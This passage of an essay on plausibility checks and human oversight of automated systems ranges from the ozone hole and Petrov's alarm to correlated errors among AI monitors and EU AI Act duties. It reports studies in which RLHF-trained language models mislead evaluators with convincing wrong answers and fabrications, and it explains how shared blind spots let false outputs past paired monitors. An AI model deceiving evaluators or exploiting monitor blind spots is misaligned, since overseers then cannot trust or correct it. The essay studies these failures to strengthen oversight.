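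There had been other chances to notice. In October 1983 Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre about readings of around 200 units and asked whether satellites could confirm them. A different centre ran the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there heard about his letter. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings at a conference in 1984. According to another comment on Schmidt's article, people at the conference told him to check his instrument's calibration.

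An even earlier clue is harder to interpret. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting the places where NASA's software had rejected satellite data from 1970 and 1971. The rejected low readings were mostly over Antarctica. He presented the plots in 1978, and senior scientists discussed them for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion. Kleespies believes he had seen an early sign of ozone destruction. Bhartia and McPeters say only that it was unclear at the time whether such readings were errors.

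### The overseer's knowledge is also a model

NASA and the physicists both doubted their readings and sought another measurement, but they had different grounds for doubt. A neutrino faster than light would have contradicted relativity, which had passed many direct tests. An ozone reading below 180 units contradicted no law of nature, only NASA's expectation, which came from past readings and from forecasts that turned out to omit important chemistry in the cold polar air.

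An overseer's background knowledge is itself a model, and it can be misspecified. Nobody had reliably measured less than 180 units, which was a good reason to doubt lower readings until the atmosphere changed. Nothing in the old record could have shown when that would happen.

The South Pole station escaped suspicion because its record was good and its readings were normal. But a faulty instrument can produce a normal reading, and that error is harder to catch because nobody has a reason to look for it.

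The pattern of the flags also suggested that the flagged readings might be real. Satellite readings from the rest of the world looked normal, whereas random errors would have been scattered more widely. However, McPeters noted that the instrument was noisier when the sun was low, as it is near the poles, so a technical fault could also have affected Antarctica most. The team needed a correct ground measurement to settle the question.

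### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematical assumptions can also fail after decades of trust. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of a group of on–off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. With n switches there are 2<sup>n</sup> settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

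Specialists believed such hypotheses without being certain of them. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

His co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons in about 2024 and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a much faster algorithm and failed, and he thought none existed. He had a further reason for the more famous belief that P does not equal NP, which was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in a huge class. He wished he had an equally good reason for believing ETH.

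On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time as

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The O hides a constant factor, but the exponent divided by n still shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c in ETH's lower bound. Anthropic published its own refutation of ETH in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

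The improvement appears only for problems too large for any computer's memory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, so practical experience with 3-SAT could never have shown that ETH was false.

The failure of earlier searches was better evidence, but its strength depended on who had been searching. Decades without success showed that a faster algorithm was hard for people to find, which became a weaker reason to think none existed once AI systems joined the search. Two of Gasarch's other favourite assumptions were disproved in the same month. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, but Anthropic's AI found an algorithm that takes only about n<sup>1.9992</sup>. Gasarch suggests assuming n<sup>1.5</sup>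 instead, at least until an AI finds a faster algorithm than that.

Fortnow points out that results derived from ETH may still be true. Many problems may be as hard as researchers thought, but researchers now need a different argument to show it. In Pollock's terms, the refutation of ETH undercuts those results but does not rebut them.

### Why a checked proof outweighs an expert's doubts

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which the author spells out every logical step and a program checks that each one follows. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is surprising or who wrote the proof.

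Suppose an expert puts the odds that ETH is true at 99 to 1. (The figures in this example are invented.) A long handwritten proof that ETH is false may contain a hidden mistake. According to Novaknown, László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before another mathematician found a serious error, which Babai then repaired. If the handwritten proof is only ten times as likely to appear when ETH is false as when it is true, the odds are still about 10 to 1 in favour of ETH, and the expert can reasonably doubt the proof. If a machine-checked proof is 100,000 times as likely to appear when ETH is false, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 against ETH. The expert's initial belief is the same in both cases, but machine checking removes most of the chance that the argument is unsound, which is P(not A) in Ord and colleagues' formula.

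A small chance of error remains because the checker is itself software. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that let Lean accept a tiny, bogus proof of a theorem whose real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A plausibility check is useful here, since anyone who knows the theorem would be suspicious of a proof that short. The evidence against ETH also goes beyond Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another a month later.

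Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one the author meant to prove. According to the documentation for Anthropic's proof, which Novaknown quotes, "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". If a file defined running time so that trying every setting counted as a single step, exhaustive search would be fast, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that had nothing to do with ETH.

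The real files differed from the papers in smaller ways. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log n)<sup>2</sup> in place of log log n, but this still refutes ETH. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Both companies' files also measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers referred to an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher using AI tools, reported further machine checks connecting the two.

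Someone still has to compare the formal definition of ETH with the textbook one. This is much easier than judging the whole proof, because the statement is short and the reader can ignore the thousands of steps that Lean has already checked. An expert's sense of plausibility is also useful here, since a definition that makes a famous problem easy is probably wrong.

### AI systems that doubt the date

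A language model's knowledge mostly ends with its training data, but people use it for months or years afterwards. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date and apologised once it could look up live information.

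Gemini 3 treated true news in a similar way. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, by the writer of an AI newsletter, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning said it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". In the discussion of *Gemini's hypothetical present*, one commenter says Gemini's reasoning often looks like this. Another wonders whether the cause is training to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text and may try to convince the AI of strange things.

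That explanation is a guess, and the training data point to a simpler one. Anything written before 2025 that describes late 2025 must be a forecast or fiction. A system that checks new text against its training data will therefore tend to treat real news from that period as invented. But people use a language model only after its training data end, so it should treat the current date as later than anything in that data.

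These are anecdotes about one language model, and they don't show how often it made the mistake. The same problem could affect any AI system that checks facts from memory. A system trained before October 2026 would have very good reason to reject the statement that ETH is false, since its training data would describe ETH as open or probably true. Tests with nonsensical questions wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they reward a system for objecting.

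### Strict and lenient checks

An overseer can avoid rejecting true reports by accepting more surprising outputs, but will then accept more false ones. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 surprising outputs, of which 50 are true. A strict check rejects 98% of the false outputs and 60% of the true ones. A lenient check rejects 80% of the false outputs and 10% of the true ones. (These rates are invented.)

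| Check | True, accepted | True, rejected | False, accepted | False, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 30 | 19 | 931 |
| Lenient | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 |

Accuracy is a poor way to compare the two checks. The strict check makes the right decision 95.1% of the time and the lenient one 80.5%, but an overseer who rejected everything would be right 95% of the time and miss every true output. The lenient check accepts 25 more true outputs than the strict one and 171 more false ones, or about seven false outputs for each true one. It is the better choice only if rejecting a true output is at least seven times as bad as accepting a false one.

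An overseer can do better by investigating implausible outputs with independent evidence than by rejecting them outright. Suppose the overseer sends the 961 outputs that fail the strict check to a separate test that is right 90% of the time. The test clears 27 of the 30 true outputs and about 93 of the false ones. In total, the overseer accepts 47 true outputs and about 112 false ones. The lenient check accepts fewer true outputs and more false ones.

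This requires 961 tests that can catch the system's errors. OPERA's second run was a poor test of the first because it used the same clock. The South Pole station was independent of the satellite, but its readings were wrong.

### When there is no time to look

Waiting did little harm in both scientific cases. Nobody had to act on the neutrino result, and the search for ground measurements delayed NASA's ozone report by a few months. Schmidt thinks that another group would soon have reported the hole if Farman hadn't. NASA had also kept the flagged readings, so its scientists could go back and process them properly, which an overseer can't do after deleting an implausible output.

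Sometimes the harm would come before an overseer could gather more evidence. A car approaching a doubtful stop sign has only seconds. In 1983, waiting for ground radar would have used about half the warning time. An overseer who can't wait has to act on the odds and the stakes, as in the calculation for Petrov's alarm. If possible, the first response should be reversible, such as waking the leadership without launching anything, so that later evidence can still change the decision.

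## Can false outputs be made to look plausible?

Petrov's false alarm probably came from sunlight on clouds, and nobody had designed it to convince him. It showed five missiles, which looked wrong to him because he knew what a real attack should look like. But developers train many AI systems partly on human approval, which tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they don't. Passing a plausibility check is then weaker evidence that an output is true. A second overseer can help, but not much if it misses the same errors as the first.

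### Rewarding answers that seem right

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what seems correct to them, so a wrong answer that looks right earns as high a rating as a right one. Training reinforces whatever raised the rating, so the language model can learn to produce such answers without any intention to deceive.

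In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, half of them right, and its overseer approves 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the approved answers are right. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing without correcting any of them. The overseer still approves 45 right answers but now approves 35 wrong ones. The system seems to have improved because its approval rate has risen from 65% to 80%, but only 56% of the approved answers are now right.

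Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small, long-outdated language models. The first answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The second model wrote computer programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They did this to imitate human evaluators, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study.

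The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
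|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41% | 65% | 6 points |
| Passages, general reward | 47% | 70% | 9 points |
| Programs | 30% | 48% | 14 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly more time on programs written after training than on those written before.

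The wrong outputs showed fewer signs of error after training. Before training, the language model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which a reader could notice without opening the passage. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one programming example, the program it wrote after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The program it wrote before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its faults were easier to find.

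### What later work changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not determine which answer was correct. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore teach the language model to sound right, but was unlikely to teach it to answer correctly.

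They repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer language model and giving the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the apparent exploitation of the reward disappeared. However, they tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

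The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead people, but the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after this particular training still stands. The critique also suggests that the problem is to be expected when the reward can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that language models they trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that overseers can't check well, where they also most need a plausibility check.

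Other experiments support the general mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often language models made a positive claim when the truth was unknown or negative. After training for immediate user satisfaction, the rate rose from 21% to 85% when the truth was unknown and from 12% to 68% when it was negative. These were also small, old language models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding language models only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. But guidance on which strategies to use, a better starting point and a reward that accounted for how the persuasion worked could make the models both better behaved and more persuasive. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, provided they can recognise the bad strategies well enough to penalise them.

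### Two overseers with the same blind spots

Adding a second monitor as a precaution helps only if it catches some of the false outputs that the first one misses. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false outputs and each monitor misses 100 of them. If their errors are independent, the second monitor misses 10% of the 100 that the first one missed, so only 10 outputs, or 1% of the total, get past both. If both monitors miss the same 100 outputs, 10% of the total still get through.

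Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the monitors miss false outputs at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, then

P(both miss) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When both rates are 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that both miss 5.5%. This is halfway between the 1% for two independent monitors and the 10% for a single one.

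Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared error by counting how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

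In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the measure is called CAPA. It compares how often two language models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

κ<sub>p</sub> = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and c<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected if the monitors' errors were independent. Two monitors that each judge 90% of false outputs correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 95%, CAPA is 0.13 divided by 0.18, or 0.72, and both miss 7.5% of the false outputs. The full version also uses the probability each language model assigns to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

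Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. These results come from multiple-choice questions and don't show what causes the similarity, so they are only a rough guide to how monitors behave when reviewing long tasks.

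The pattern seems to hold for much newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those questions. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as among three judges from Google.

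Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine language models from seven families gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges on one reasoning task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing a monitor from another model family therefore helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read language models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In the example with two 10% miss rates, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%.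 Lowering both miss rates to 8% while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would have about the same effect.

An AI system that monitors itself is an extreme case. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own previous turn. Merely telling them that an action is theirs has little effect. A fresh copy of the system can avoid this leniency, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

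Training on approval makes shared blind spots more harmful. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of false outputs, and a system is trained to satisfy the first until its only remaining false outputs are ones that monitor misses. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second should still catch 90% of the remaining false outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it should catch only about 40%. The same can happen when the second overseer is a person, because a reward model learns from human ratings and can pick up human weaknesses.

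### Is a person more independent?

People seem to make somewhat different mistakes from AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, while the correlation between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60.

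The table shows what the two-overseer formula gives for these correlations when each overseer misses 10% of false outputs. The correlations come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

| Pair of overseers | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| A group of people and an AI system (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 4.7% |
| Leading AI systems (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
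| Claude Sonnet and Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10% |

A person is therefore the better second overseer if equally accurate, but is still far from independent. If the person misses 30% of false outputs instead of 10%, then at a correlation of 0.41, 8.6% get past both overseers, which is more than would get past the two AI systems.

Human and AI errors overlap partly because people and AI systems draw on much of the same information. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even people who decide separately can make correlated errors because they share information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated, and asking the AI to be contrarian or use different information did not reliably change this.

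AI assistance can increase the overlap between human and model errors. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, groups without help were right 37% of the time. Groups that chose from three answers it suggested were right 21% of the time, although they did better on questions it had answered correctly. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the change, though automation bias would produce this pattern.

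People may also already believe some of the same AI system's mistakes, because they increasingly use chatbots to learn about the world. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in the Reuters Institute's latest survey of almost 100,000 people. The Decoder reports that 33% in the same survey mentioned using chatbots to check the reliability of news sources. An overseer who learned a false claim from a chatbot last month may find it plausible today without consulting any AI.

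There is little direct evidence of how far people have picked up AI systems' shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three older AI systems' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro then tested whether human forecasts had moved toward the AI systems' predictions after ChatGPT appeared, and found no effect beyond what was explained by both moving toward the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were experts, who are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

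### A false scenario has to fit many facts

A good reason for optimism about plausibility checks is that a false scenario implies other observations, and an overseer needs to find only one that doesn't match the evidence. A fault that showed Petrov 500 missiles would have removed his main objection, but ground radars would still not have detected warheads 15 minutes later.

A system can make a false output fit the facts it knows, but any fit with other facts is luck. As an invented example, suppose a false output has implications for ten facts that the overseer can check, and each one the system doesn't know has an independent 80% chance of fitting anyway. If the system knows none of them, the output fits all ten only 11% of the time. If it knows eight, the output fits all ten 64% of the time, and if it knows all ten, the check is useless. The strength of the check therefore depends less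 on the number of facts than on how many of them the system doesn't know.

Specialist knowledge can provide such facts. In conversations analysed in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an expert in Italian comics kept questioning a chatbot until it invented something the expert could recognise as false. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of court rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they followed some bad recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right.

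But many false outputs have few noticeable consequences. Most of the errors in the chatbot conversations were small, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Two users preferred the answer with the most mistakes. An argument can also mislead using only true statements, by leaving out the ones that count against it. Wen and colleagues found that their trained language model sometimes quoted real parts of a passage selectively to support a wrong answer, so checking the quotations would not have exposed the error.

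An overseer needs both the necessary information and enough time to use it. The evaluators in that experiment had the whole passage, while the language model had trained on shortened ones, so the evaluators had the kind of advantage this argument relies on. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and the evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The overseer also has to know which claim to check, which becomes harder as AI systems write down less of their reasoning.

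Looking for contradictions doesn't solve this, because a false account can be consistent. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of language models about claims and their opposites, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and an overseer can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are as consistent as correct ones. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what typical pairs agreed on was false, but an overseer could prove from contradictions only that at least 2% to 11% was false.

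The overseer then needs a fact from a separate source, and may not realise that the source they consult is the one that produced the output. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

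## How can oversight be arranged so that the check is made?

People who check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot could usually have consulted a better source. An organisation can make this kind of check less likely by deciding in advance what overseers write down, what information they have, which second source they consult and who can stop an action.

### Expectations written beforehand

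Petrov could immediately doubt a five-missile attack because his training had taught him to expect hundreds. An overseer without such an expectation has to form one while looking at the output, and may adjust it until the output seems reasonable. Writing down an expectation before seeing the output makes this harder, and also makes it harder to reject an unwelcome output by searching it for something odd. Prior predictive checks apply a similar idea to statistical models.

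A useful note describes what the output would look like in a fault as well as in a real event. Five missiles were evidence of a false alarm only because a fault was more likely than an attack to show so few. The note should also include instructions for output that doesn't match what was expected. NASA's lower limit for ozone was a written expectation, and it did no lasting harm because NASA kept and investigated the readings below it.

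For some events, a schedule is enough. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The instruction sorts planned domestic and cooperative launches by how likely sensors are to detect them, and one category covers research rockets. An officer with such a list has an innocent explanation ready when a lone rocket appears.

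Some evidence supports a related method, in which people make a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people did better with an algorithm when they worked this way. They answered the question itself rather than describing what a real event would look like, but in both methods the overseer forms a view before the output can influence it.

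### Information the system did not use

An overseer can't tell what is outside a system's model without knowing what went into it. The organisation should therefore give the overseer a list of the system's inputs and a source of information that isn't on the list, such as a recent photograph or a telephone call to someone at the scene. For the Colorado child-protection teams, that source was the new allegation.

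*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three factors that determine whether overseers catch errors: how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are, and whether the available interventions work. This helps explain why extra information isn't enough. Extra information makes errors easier to detect, but most of the bail judges had it and still overrode their algorithm badly.

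### Two kinds of sensor

A second source is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. US nuclear early warning relies on this principle, which officers call dual phenomenology. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, says an assessment is most credible when two independent sources "using different physical principles" report the same event. It gives the example of radar and infrared satellites. Sunlit clouds can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but they don't reflect radar as a missile does.

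Staff first compare the sensors' reports with each other and with intelligence. They then hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the warning is valid. For North America, the final assessment combines the sensor data with a commander's judgement, so someone has a chance to ask whether the attack makes sense.

The earlier calculation for Petrov's alarm can be extended to show how much a second sensor adds. On an ordinary night, the satellite alarm left the odds of an attack at about 1 to 101. Suppose, using invented rates, that radar would confirm 90% of real attacks and one in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms. Confirmation then multiplies the odds by 900, to about 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. If some common cause leads the radar to confirm one false alarm in ten, the odds rise only ninefold, and the probability of an attack is about 8%.

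A research rocket is one such common cause. Both sensors would correctly detect it, but their agreement wouldn't show why somebody launched it. Dual phenomenology protects well against false detections but poorly against misreading a real launch, so the overseer still has to consider the whole scenario.

Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. Hayes reports that commanders facing short-range missiles have chosen "assured" warning (the instruction's term), which gives them the fastest possible report but more false ones. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. The difference is sensible because troops who take shelter needlessly lose little, while a leader who retaliates against a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

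### Pausing without proving a fault

If overseers have to find the fault before they can stop a system, most will be too late. The OPERA physicists, for example, took months to find the fault in their experiment. An overseer should be able to pause an action by stating a doubt, and someone else can then look for the cause.

The US instruction lets the crew switch off the equipment that distributes reports when a problem in the system is producing false ones, until somebody has corrected it. In peacetime, operators in the regional missile warning system must also take two separate actions to release a message, which guards against slips. A site commander can drop the second action in a crisis. That saves time when it is shortest, but it is also when an accidental report could do the most harm.

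A pause can cause a miss, so it needs a time limit and a named person who decides what happens next. Otherwise a doubtful output is rejected by default, without anyone deciding to reject it. The system also has to be safe while paused. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection, for example, is a hazard.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these measures for "high-risk" AI systems (the current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state.

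For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who examine the same blurred image may well make the same mistake, so adding a second reviewer protects less than adding a second kind of sensor.

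The Act also comes close to requiring a pause without proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator, even if it doesn't know what is wrong.

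As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, as they explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

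The July amendment also softened companies' related duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Whether oversight rules work

Nobody can yet observe how Article 14 works in practice, but Green has studied similar rules in 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies assume, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the workers who use it.

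Facial recognition illustrates both problems. Police in London judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some official guidance also treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that oversight isn't real. This is a poor test, because if a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect overseer will override it in only 2% of cases. Pressure to override it more often will add errors.

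Green is right that giving people the power to override an algorithm doesn't mean they will use it well, as the bail judges show. But his conclusion is too sweeping if it means that human oversight can't work. He acknowledges that the Allegheny call workers caught many wrong scores, and the later Colorado trial is better evidence that people can add something useful. His proposal allows for such cases. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. That would be slow, and evidence from one office may not apply to another, but it is better than assuming that any human reviewer is good enough.

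Article 14 avoids part of the criticism because it requires oversight to be effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares it with the EU's older data-protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. The paper also points out that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be to satisfy Article 14.

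Awareness of automation bias doesn't eliminate it either. Research that Green cites found that it persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it doesn't show whether the assistance made the clinicians worse overall.

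### When people and AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI system can lower its accuracy. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI and compared them with their own 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. They express differences in performance in standard deviations.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
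|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone, so the second row rests on much less evidence. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of the two is chosen from the same results and may have scored higher by luck.

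*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. If the people had copied the AI every time, they would have got about four more answers right in every 100. They therefore introduced more errors than they corrected when they departed from its advice.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 analysis as finding that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. The combinations also tended to do well at creating content and badly at making decisions, which is discouraging for oversight. In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three tasks with examples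 unlike its training data, where a human check might seem most useful.

In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did relatively better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the case for a plausibility check, because an overseer who looks for a broken leg is doing a different task from the AI instead of repeating the calculation, which is what the AI does best.

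They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas Green cites studies in which explanations mainly made people trust wrong advice. Both can be true if the AI is better than the person, because more trust then raises the person's average score even though it also leads them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### Firm rules inside an AI system

A rule that an AI system doesn't reconsider in each case can also act as a check on its reasoning. The constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but includes firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

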